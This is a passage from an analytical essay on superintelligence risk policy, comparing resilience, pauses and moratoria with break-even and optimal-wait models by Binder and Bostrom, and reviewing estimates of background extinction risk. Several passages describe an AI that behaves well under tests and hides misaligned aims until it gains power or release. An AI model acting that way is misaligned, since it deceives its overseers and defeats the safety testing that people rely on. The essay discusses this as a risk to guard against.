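### Resilience instead of prohibition

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, which they call nonproliferation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that rivals can match the most advanced systems within months, so restrictions would delay them only briefly. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could leave a society that had relied on restrictions unprepared.

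Resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to report software flaws, and helping hospitals and power grids test their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that no human can match. The tools were free to everyone, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. They also admit that such changes have been painful in the past, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that the transition to AI will not be smooth by default. They criticise governments for doing too little so far.

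Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can keep up. A biological weapon may be cheap to use but too expensive for anyone to defend against, and even where defenders win in the end, attackers may do enormous damage first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two policies conflict. Making AI models freely available would help many people defend themselves, but could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control, if such a thing is possible. Restricting the models might contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on the same few systems.

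The case for holding the risk low depends heavily on whether smaller failures would come before a fatal one. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and causes a disaster, a speculative risk because research may show that its probability is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. They know that an AI might behave well during tests and cause harm only after gaining power, but they regard this as an engineering problem, since researchers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. In their 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are wrong about even one sufficiently capable system, nobody will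 be able to correct the mistake.

### What a falling risk adds up to

Supporters of a ban and supporters of resilience can both object that the break-even formula assumes a constant yearly risk. Holding the risk low gives people time to make the world safer, partly by learning from accidents that fall short of catastrophe. They can also reverse most decisions they make during that time, such as a ban or a safety rule, but nobody can undo a launch that has killed everyone.

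Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 2% of its value every year (g = −2%). It halves after about 34 years and reaches a tenth of its original level after 114. The total hazard over all future years is

h + 0.98h + 0.98²h + … = h/0.02 = 0.1%/2% = 5%.

The chance that the catastrophe ever happens is 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9%, and most of that risk falls within the first century. A gamble with an r of 10% is therefore worse than this hold over any time horizon, even if it leads to perfect safety. Under a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the same gamble would be better over horizons longer than about 105 years.

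The total hazard is the starting risk divided by the rate at which it falls. The table gives the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, which is also the highest one-time risk that could be worth taking for the sake of survival, however long the horizon.

| Starting yearly risk | falls 0.5% a year | falls 1% a year | falls 2% a year | falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
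| 0.1% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 86.5% | 63.2% | 39.3% | 18.1% |

Reducing the yearly risk over time helps much less if that risk starts high. If it starts at 1% and falls by 2% a year, the total chance of catastrophe is still 39%. The risk would have to fall by 20% a year to bring that total down to about 5%.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for living with a yearly risk. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945, although states have neither abolished them nor found a way to make them harmless. Governments have also reduced the danger in some ways, cutting the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, an average fall of more than 4% a year. But the number of warheads is a poor measure of the chance of war, and the reduction has slowed.

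The table shows how likely 81 years without nuclear war would be at different levels of yearly risk. People sometimes take this record as proof that the yearly risk is tiny.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%. Someone who first thought these two equally likely should now favour 0.1% by only about two to one. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a 10% chance of nuclear war per decade as an example of an estimate an analyst might give. That is about 1% a year, which would have given humanity a 43% chance of avoiding nuclear war until now. Humanity has come close at least once, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

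A nuclear war also might not be an existential catastrophe. If, hypothetically, one nuclear war in ten were existential, a 1% yearly chance of war would mean an h of 0.1%. The record since 1945 therefore shows that people can live with such a danger for several decades, but it is weak evidence about their chances over the next thousand years.

It is also unclear how far the precedent applies to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2026 essay that nuclear nonproliferation worked, at enormous cost, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Scher and colleagues think chips can be that bottleneck for now, because they are expensive and specialised and an advanced system needs thousands of them. Chips could be a bottleneck now and stop being one later, since better algorithms steadily reduce the number a developer needs.

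### If the risk stops falling

The main objection is that holding wins over long horizons only if its yearly risk keeps falling. Bostrom expects the risk from technologies other than AI to grow, and cheaper AI could add to it. Even if the risk does not rise, it may stop falling. Suppose the yearly risk falls by 2% a year from 0.1% to 0.01% and then stays there, perhaps because new dangers appear as fast as people deal with old ones. A one-time 10% risk that leads to perfect safety would then break even with holding after about 720 years. If the yearly risk instead fell to the natural level of one in a million before levelling off, breaking even would take about 56,000 years.

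The yearly risk also has to fall fast enough. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and halves in the first hundred years, but takes another two hundred years to halve again, then another four hundred, and so on. Although the risk never stops falling, the yearly risks add up to infinity, so catastrophe is eventually certain. The cumulative risk matches that of the 10% gamble after about 187 years.

How much this matters to supporters of the hold depends on their estimate of r. If r is 95%, a hold whose yearly risk never falls below 0.01% keeps the total risk below the gamble's for almost 30,000 years, so Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the yearly risk to keep falling forever. For the hold to be safer than the gamble over the next thousand years when r is 10%, a yearly risk that starts at 0.1% and falls by 2% a year has to get below about 0.007% before it levels off.

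## The case for waiting before taking the risk

If safety research lowers the one-time risk r over time, people can hold for some years and then gamble, instead of gambling now or holding forever. How long they should wait depends on how fast r falls and how dangerous waiting is.

### When another year of waiting pays

Bostrom cites a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. In Binder's model, humanity faces a yearly risk h until it launches a superintelligence. The launch either kills everyone or ends all existential risk for good, and the only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible. Let r(t) be the one-time risk of a launch after t years. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, so its chance of success is

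exp(−ht) × (1 − r(t)).

One more year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion h and raises the second, because r has fallen. Waiting pays as long as the proportional gain is larger than the loss:

−r′(t)/(1 − r(t)) > h,

where −r′(t) is the amount by which r falls in a year. Suppose r is 20% and a year of research would bring it down to 19%. The chance of a successful launch would rise from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%. People should therefore wait unless the yearly risk is above 1.25%.

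Now suppose r falls at a constant rate k, so that r(t) = r₀ × exp(−kt), where r₀ is the risk of launching today. The yearly fall is then k × r, and waiting stops paying when kr/(1 − r) = h. Solving for r gives the highest one-time risk worth taking:

r* = h/(h + k).

Humanity reaches that level after ln(r₀/r*)/k years. If r₀ is already below r*, humanity should launch at once. For a launch that would carry a 20% risk today, each cell of the table gives the best wait and the one-time risk at the end of it.

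| r falls each year by | h = 0.01% | h = 0.1% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its value | 300 years, 1.0% | 79 years, 9.0% | no wait, 20% |
| 5% | 90 years, 0.19% | 46 years, 1.9% | 4 years, 16% |
| 20% | 27 years, 0.045% | 17 years, 0.45% | 7 years, 4.3% |
| 50% | 10 years, 0.014% | 7 years, 0.14% | 4 years, 1.4% |

In the model, if launching now carries a 20% risk (r₀), waiting is better whenever the yearly rate of safety progress (k) is more than four times the yearly background risk (h). If h is 0.1%, safety progress only needs to exceed 0.4% a year. Anyone who would accept a 20% risk now for the sake of humanity's survival must therefore think either that h is large or that safety research is nearly useless. An actor with a private reason to hurry, such as a government that expects to lose a war, faces a higher yearly risk of its own and would launch sooner.

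Waiting before launching can also be safer than holding forever when the yearly risk of holding keeps falling. If the yearly risk h starts at 0.1% and falls by 2% a year, holding forever carries a total risk of about 4.9%. If the one-time risk r starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, it is best to wait about 19 years and launch when r is 0.3%. The total risk, including the risk during the wait, is then just under 2%.

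This result depends on r falling towards zero. Research may be unable to remove some of the danger, for example if nobody can test how a system behaves once it is powerful enough to resist correction. If r can never go below 5%, launching at any date is worse than holding with the falling yearly risk. With the same 5% floor but h staying at 0.1%, people should still wait about 16 years before launching, but the total risk is 6.9%, compared with 2.1% if research could remove all the danger. So launching later makes sense only if research can bring r below the total remaining risk of continuing to hold.

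### The best launch date for people now alive

Bostrom asks the same question on behalf of people who are already alive, for whom waiting is much more dangerous. He keeps the figures behind his 97% threshold, so a person's yearly risk of dying is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, after a successful one. If the launch takes place after t years, the average person's remaining life expectancy is

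E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − r(t))/m₁.

The first part is the years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the highest risk worth taking and the best launch date:

r* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

t* = (1/k) × ln(r₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)).

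If m₁ is small enough to ignore, the first formula is Binder's with m₀ in place of h. The two models therefore differ mainly in how dangerous waiting is. Bostrom puts the danger at 2.5% a year for an individual, while for the species it might be 0.1%.

If launching today carries a 20% risk, and that risk falls by a fifth of its value every year (k is about 0.223), Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 3.2 years and a launch at a risk of 9.8%. Binder's formula, with h at 0.1%, gives a wait of 17 years and a launch at a risk of 0.45%. The table compares the results of several launch dates.

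| Launch after | One-time risk | Average years left to people now alive | Humanity's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 1,120 | 80.0% |
| 3.2 years | 9.8% | 1,169 | 89.9% |
| 10 years | 2.1% | 1,076 | 96.9% |
| 17 years | 0.45% | 925 | 97.9% |
| 30 years | 0.02% | 682 | 97.0% |

Some delay is better than an immediate launch on both measures, but the two conflict over longer delays. Extending the delay from 3.2 years to 17 raises humanity's chance of success by eight percentage points but reduces the average living person's expected life by 244 years, because about a third of the people alive today would die before the launch. A ten-year delay achieves most of the gain in survival with less than half the loss of expected life.

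The 3.2-year figure is probably too low even by Bostrom's measure. His count of daily deaths comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. A constant 2.5% yearly risk of death gives the right average of 40 years of life left, but it puts far too many deaths in the next few years, because most people are young or middle-aged. Whether to wait another year depends on how many people would die in that year. With a death rate between 0.75% and 1%, the best wait in this example is seven to nine years, and the risk at launch is 3% to 4%.

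People should wait longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. For a risk of 50% today, Bostrom finds that people should launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% of its value a year, wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, 3.9 years if it falls by 50% and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. Very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting. Moderate progress makes each extra year worthwhile for longer, whereas very fast progress soon makes the risk so low that further waiting gains little.

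### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

These results treat a year of life in the thirtieth century as equal to one next year. Many people care less about distant years. Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate d, which changes the highest acceptable risk to

r* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + d + k).

At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years that follow a success are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without a launch are worth about 18. If waiting does not reduce the risk, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to 44%. In the running example, discounting lengthens the best wait only from 3.2 years to 3.7. It matters most when research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its value a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

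If life after a successful launch is also better, people lose more by waiting. Bostrom's main case assumes each later year is worth twice as much as a year now. This shortens the wait, but however good the later life is, r* cannot exceed (m₀ + d)/(m₀ + d + k), which is 19.8% in the example. Even someone who expected an extremely good later life should let a 20% risk fall slightly first, since they would lose that life too in a catastrophe. When the difference in quality is large, a higher discount rate shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

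Bostrom then lets extra years of life have diminishing value. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He measures the worth of x years, after discounting and adjusting for quality, as

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra years lose value. Studies of how people value length of life suggest a γ of about 0.26. Twice as many years are then worth about 1.67 times as much, so the coin flip is a bad bet. The table adds each assumption in turn to the running example.

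| Assumptions | Best wait | One-time risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| plus a 3% discount rate | 3.7 years | 8.7% |
| plus life twice as good after success | 1.5 years | 14.3% |
| plus diminishing returns (γ = 0.26) | 2.7 years | 11.0% |

All four waits are between one and four years. Replacing the individual's risk of dying with the species' risk of extinction moves the launch date by more than a decade, much more than changing the assumptions about preferences does.

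### Reaching the capability quickly and launching slowly

Bostrom thinks r would fall unevenly during the wait, not at the constant rate used so far. Before anyone has a system ready to launch as a superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly, test it under restrictions and use it to help with their research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, then slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

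He divides the time into phases. Phase 1 lasts until the system exists. Phase 2 is the pause between having the system and launching it, and in one of his scenarios r falls during the pause at these yearly rates:

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in r | r at the end, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
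| 2d | no limit | 2% | falls slowly towards zero |

In Bostrom's model, if the system exists today and would carry a 20% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, the combined length of the two periods of fast safety progress. Another five years would lower the risk by only 2.4 percentage points, which does not make up for the people who would die in the meantime.

The same reasoning can also favor hurrying through Phase 1. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, and r would fall by 5% a year until then. Bostrom's best pause is then about nine months, which puts the launch after nearly six years at a risk of about 9.4%. If developers could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, launching at a risk of 10.5%. Hurrying brings the launch forward by four and a half years and adds about one percentage point of risk. Bostrom sums up the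 advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the risk in this scenario starts at 80%, the best plan in his model is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

These rates are Bostrom's illustrations, since nobody has measured how much safer researchers could make such a system in its first few months. The advice also assumes that reaching Phase 2 sooner does not change r. If competition makes developers careless, they will reach Phase 2 with a more dangerous system and may be unable to stop there. Bostrom says that any company's current lead over its rivals is a few months. A company that paused alone for 1.3 years would lose that lead well before the pause ended.

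The pause is also short only because of whose interests the model counts. With the same phases and a yearly risk of 0.1%, people following Binder's rule would wait through 2a, 2b, 2c and about 27 years of 2d, launching after some 33 years in total at a risk of 4.7%.

Bostrom adds safety tests to the model because people will not know how dangerous the system is. He assumes that the risk, r, is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% when the system first exists. Each time research lowers the danger by a fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current r. Just before the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

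Developers who use test results launch early after several passes and wait after repeated failures. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly, because developers no longer delay systems that are probably safe. Testing helps only if failures are visible. A system that recognised a test and behaved well until release would pass every time, misleading developers into launching sooner.

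The danger of waiting can also change during the pause. If doctors learned to slow ageing before the launch, people could reasonably wait much longer. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, after which a fifty-year delay would harm people less than a ten-year delay would now. If systems just short of superintelligence made wars or engineered diseases more likely, the best pause would be shorter.

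### Plan A: a decade's delay by agreement

A pause of years would need governments to cooperate. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, describes how that might work. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this proposal, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

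Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explains the plan in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours. Governments would forbid the sudden acceleration that might follow if AI systems took over AI research. Companies would publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could check for danger and rivals could catch up. In the mid-2030s, development would stop for some years at systems that outperform the best human experts but are not superintelligent. The parties would also agree that, if the deal collapsed, they would destroy the data centres built since it was made. Otherwise, a later race would start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the one they had called off, and would be faster.

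Plan A relies on AI systems to do much of the safety research. Kokotajlo says a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the work. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years. Researchers would first have to make the expert-level systems trustworthy, and Kokotajlo warns that a capable system with the wrong aims might hide them until it no longer needed to. The delay could therefore bring very fast progress or false reassurance, and researchers might find it hard to tell which.

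Plan A lets governments extend the pause indefinitely if the problem is still unsolved in 2040. Even so, Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan, and the authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt anything like it. Kokotajlo accepts the comparison with Russian roulette that Bostrom rejects, but thinks every alternative is worse.

Binder's rule shows what someone has to believe to launch in 2040 at that level of risk. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. As a rough reading, suppose r is 50% without the delay and 15% after ten years of it, so that it falls by about 11% of its value each year. At that rate, another year of waiting would improve humanity's chances unless the yearly risk of the paused world were above about 2.1%. The 15% covers every way the plan might end in catastrophe,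 so the launch itself should carry less risk. If the launch risk were 5%, the yearly risk would still have to be above about 1.2% to justify launching.

A paused world might be that dangerous. It would contain enormous numbers of expert-level AI systems, and in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the later 2030s. The agreement could also break down. But someone who expects a calm pause, with safety research continuing at the same speed, should want to launch well after 2040.

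### A moratorium that does not expire

In July 2026, Toby Ord proposed a different kind of delay, a moratorium. He prefers that word to "pause" because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, while a moratorium stays in force until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He has not settled where to draw the line. The options he mentions are limits on what AI systems may be able to do, on how much they may improve in a year, and on the computing power companies may use to have AI do AI research.

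Ord makes few claims about how quickly technical research would lower r. He expects progress mainly in what people know and can agree on. Today, people have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but he thinks they will be able to see the danger in existing systems if AI improves gradually. Leaders who believe their own families are at risk may then cooperate out of self-preservation.

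Ord also expects better ways of checking that others comply. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half on runways, where the other side's reconnaissance could see them. He suggests that rivals could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips. He thinks moral attitudes could change too, as they did with human cloning, which most researchers do not want to attempt.

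Ord would also require consent before lifting the moratorium. He argues that building superintelligence would be extremely hard to justify if fewer than half of humanity thought it desirable. Even a 1% extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. If r fell below Binder's r*, that would still not be enough for him, because the people exposed to the danger would not have agreed to it.

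The harm from this delay depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Ord's median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world or at least double the pace of science is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. If such AI would otherwise arrive in 2038, people would lose no cures from a moratorium adopted now for more than a decade, except that they would miss any earlier benefits of the restricted research.

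Ord admits that a moratorium could backfire. Computing power might accumulate, and many companies might wait just below the limit, ready to race as soon as governments lifted it. Restrictions on the few firms that make chipmaking equipment would reduce that danger. He also thinks a moratorium might become easier to maintain over time, as investors lost interest and people came to see it as normal. Bostrom considers this one of the dangers, because a temporary halt could become a permanent ban and deny people the benefits of superintelligence.

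The difference between a fixed pause and a moratorium matters most if safety research stalls. If r falls to 10% and then stops falling, a ten-year pause that ends on schedule exposes everyone to that 10%, while under a moratorium people continue to face the yearly risk of waiting. Refusing to launch is safer up to the break-even horizon, which is about a century if the yearly risk is 0.1% but about a decade if it is 1%.

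## How large the yearly risk is, and what uncertainty about it does

In a world that had agreed not to build superintelligence, the yearly risk h would come from natural hazards, human-made dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons, and any remaining danger from existing AI. Researchers have put a firm upper limit only on the risk from natural hazards.

### Natural extinction

Human extinction has never happened, so its yearly risk can't be calculated from past cases, and a list of known hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes might leave some out. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) therefore uses how long humanity has survived to put an upper limit on the risk from natural causes. A high yearly risk would make such long survival very unlikely. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes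 carried a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be one in ten. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and by the same one-in-ten standard its survival implies a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year.

This method may understate the risk, because only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can ask the question, and it may find a long record behind it even if the danger was great. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species takes to develop science. In their simplest model, correcting for this bias raises the limit by less than a factor of two. The correction is small because, if the danger had been great, the few species that survived to develop science would usually have done so early, and their records would be short. It becomes large only if science almost never arrives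 early, which they consider implausible.

At a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, a 10% gamble that ended all risk would take about 92,000 years to break even with holding. Few people would want to gamble if nature were the only danger. But the limit applies only to hazards that have stayed the same or shrunk since prehistory, and the study gives no similar limit for nuclear or biological weapons.

### Human-made dangers

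Researchers can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened by multiplying the chances of the steps that would lead to it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes how Hellman did this for a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a crisis has a 2% chance of starting in any year, that one in ten leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that half of those lead to full-scale war. The yearly chance of full-scale war is then 0.1%. If all three guesses are too low by a factor of two, the true figure is 0.8%. Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, because errors rarely all point the same way.

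Some researchers instead use a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to every combination of failures that could cause it. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett drew one in 2018 for all the important routes to nuclear war, but they did not calculate an overall probability. Even a simple calculation can be badly wrong. Two groups used the same model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

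*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) collects several writers' direct estimates of the total risk. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilisation would collapse by 2100, which is about 0.7% a year, although a collapse need not be an existential catastrophe. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, or 0.23% a year. That is close to Ord's 0.18%, and both figures include the danger from advanced AI, which a hold is meant to remove.

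Philosophers have also tried to estimate the risk with almost no evidence about particular dangers. The doomsday argument assumes that people alive now are unlikely to be among the very first humans who will ever live, and infers that humanity's future is probably not enormously longer than its past. According to Beard and colleagues, one version puts the chance of extinction at less than 2.5% over the next 5,100 years, and another puts it at 20% within a century. Spread evenly over time, these are yearly risks of less than 0.0005% and about 0.22%, so the second is at least 450 times the first.

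### What forecasts of AI catastrophe measure

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The question set no time limit. Respondents who believed in a constant yearly risk should have answered 100%, because any constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Those who answered 5% must have been thinking of a one-time risk, or one that fades. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean answer of 14.4% for the next hundred years, which is almost as high as the mean with no time limit. Respondents may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or paid little attention to the period.

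An AI forecast mixes three quantities: the chance that someone builds a superintelligence, which we can call a, the one-time risk r if they do, and the yearly risk h if nobody does. Leaving aside when the launch happens,

forecast = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − exp(−hT)).

Each row of the table produces a forecast of about 10% for the coming century.

| Chance that someone builds it (a) | One-time risk (r) | Yearly risk if nobody does (h) |
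|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | any value |
| 50% | 15% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 0% | any value | 0.105% |

In the third row, launching is certain death and holding is perfectly safe, so someone with that view should never launch. In the fourth, holding carries a 10% risk per century, which might make a launch with a small r attractive. We cannot tell from a forecast of 10% which view is right.

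Some estimates come closer to r. According to Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming that people develop AI that can outperform humans at every task. They also quote estimates of 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, but neither estimate specifies a time period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and warns that people define the catastrophe differently and make different assumptions about how institutions will respond. A low estimate may therefore reflect confidence that governments will intervene, in which case it is a poor argument against intervention.

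Wording may matter too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked a version of the 2023 question with the word "unimpeded" added, gave a median answer in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The added word is one likely reason for the higher answer, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the 2023 question. Their answers are weak independent evidence because the models learned from texts that include people's published estimates, and the question still has no time limit.

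The closest thing to an estimate of the risk in a world without the dangerous step comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts answered once for a world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and again for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The table gives the median expert's answers and the average yearly risk they imply.

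| AI progress until 2030 | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.14% |

The rapid figures still imply a risk of about 0.11% a year between 2050 and 2100, half the rate before 2030, so they do not describe one dangerous moment followed by safety.

The slow-world figures allow a rough estimate of h. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk in the slow world to AI, so the 2% risk from AI suggests a total of nearly 7% by 2100, or 0.09% a year. If one in ten of these catastrophes were existential, h would be about 0.009%, and a 10% gamble would break even after about 1,200 years. If all of them were existential, it would break even after about 110 years. Nobody has good evidence about what share would be existential. The estimate is also too high for a true hold in one respect,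 because the slow world assumes slow progress only until 2030, so its risk includes that of a superintelligence built in 2060, which a true hold would prevent.

### How good the estimates are

Beard and colleagues graded methods of estimating existential risk on their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, how easily small research groups can use them and how useful the results are. The grades run from very low to high. The table applies the grades for rigour and handling of uncertainty to the estimates above.

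| Estimate | Yearly risk | Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction | below 0.00012% | Extrapolation from past data | Low | Low |
| Doomsday argument | below 0.0005% to 0.22% | Abstract argument | Very low | Very low |
| Ord, all causes | 0.18% | One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low |
| 2008 conference, extinction | 0.23% | Survey | Medium | Low |
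| Forecasting Research Institute, slow AI progress | 0.03% | Survey | Medium | Low |

The grades apply to methods, and the fossil study deserves a higher grade than its method received, because it estimates only an upper limit and includes a test for the bias most likely to make that limit wrong. The survey estimates for 2100 probably deserve less trust than their grade suggests. Beard and colleagues report that even the forecasters with the best records became much less accurate on events more than twelve months ahead.

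All the AI estimates in their review relied on subjective opinion. They recommended structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. Until there are better figures, a reasonable person could put h anywhere from 0.001% to 1%.

### Why an uncertain risk behaves like a falling one

Using the average of such a range in the break-even formula gives the wrong answer, and over long periods the error is very large.

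Suppose the yearly risk is either 1% or 0.01%, with even odds, and stays the same forever. Humanity has almost no chance of surviving a thousand years at the higher risk and a 90% chance at the lower one, so its overall chance is the average of the two, about 45%. Calculating from the average yearly risk of 0.505% instead gives exp(−5.05), or 0.6%, which is far too low because the risk is either 1% every year or 0.01% every year.

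The economist Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the general result for interest rates. At a constant interest rate, the present value of a distant dollar shrinks exponentially, as the chance of survival does under a constant yearly risk. When the rate is uncertain, Weitzman argued, one should average these shrinking values and not the rates themselves. Applied to h, with probability pᵢ for each possible rate hᵢ, the effective yearly risk after t years is

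Σ pᵢ hᵢ exp(−hᵢt) / Σ pᵢ exp(−hᵢt).

The effective yearly risk is an average of the possible rates, each weighted in proportion to the chance that humanity would still be alive if that rate were true. The weights on high rates shrink fastest over time, so the effective risk falls towards the lowest possible rate.

| After | Chance that h is 1%, given survival | Effective yearly risk | Survival | Survival at the average rate |
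|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 0.505% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 years | 27% | 0.28% | 68% | 60% |
| 300 years | 5% | 0.06% | 51% | 22% |
| 1,000 years | 0.005% | 0.01% | 45% | 0.6% |

Long survival is evidence that the yearly risk was low all along, so people who are still alive after three centuries should believe they are probably in the safer world, even though neither world has become safer. Downey's *Hazard and Survival* gives a medical example in which a patient is equally likely at first to belong to a group whose disease tends to progress or to one whose disease seldom does. Each year without progression makes the second group more likely, and after four years the expected yearly risk has fallen from 2% to 1.96%.

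Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, reached the same conclusion about rewards that might never arrive. Someone who does not know the constant risk of losing a reward should value it as if that risk fell with time. If the unknown rate follows an exponential distribution with average H, which makes low rates more likely than high ones, the chance of surviving T years is 1/(1 + HT), as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* shows. With an average of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years, compared with 37% if the rate is known to be 0.1%. Over ten thousand years, the chance is 9% if the rate is uncertain and 0.005% if it is known.

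This weakens the case for gambling when the horizon is long. The table gives the break-even horizon of a gamble that leads to perfect safety, again with even odds that the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%.

| One-time risk r | Using the average rate | Using the average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 years | 22 years |
| 30% | 71 years | 89 years |
| 50% | 137 years | 340 years |
| 60% | 181 years | 2,231 years |
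| 90% | 456 years | 16,094 years |

If the one-time risk is 10%, uncertainty about the yearly risk hardly matters, because holding reaches the same total risk too soon for survival to provide much evidence about the yearly rate. If the one-time risk is 60%, holding remains safer for two thousand years longer than the average yearly rate would suggest.

Uncertainty about the one-time risk r has no such effect, because humanity takes that risk only once and so only its average matters. Someone who thinks r is equally likely to be 0% or 20% faces the same odds as someone sure it is 10%. Equal uncertainty about r and the yearly risk therefore favours the hold. But if the gamble leads to a state whose own yearly risk s is uncertain, that uncertainty favours the gamble in the same way.

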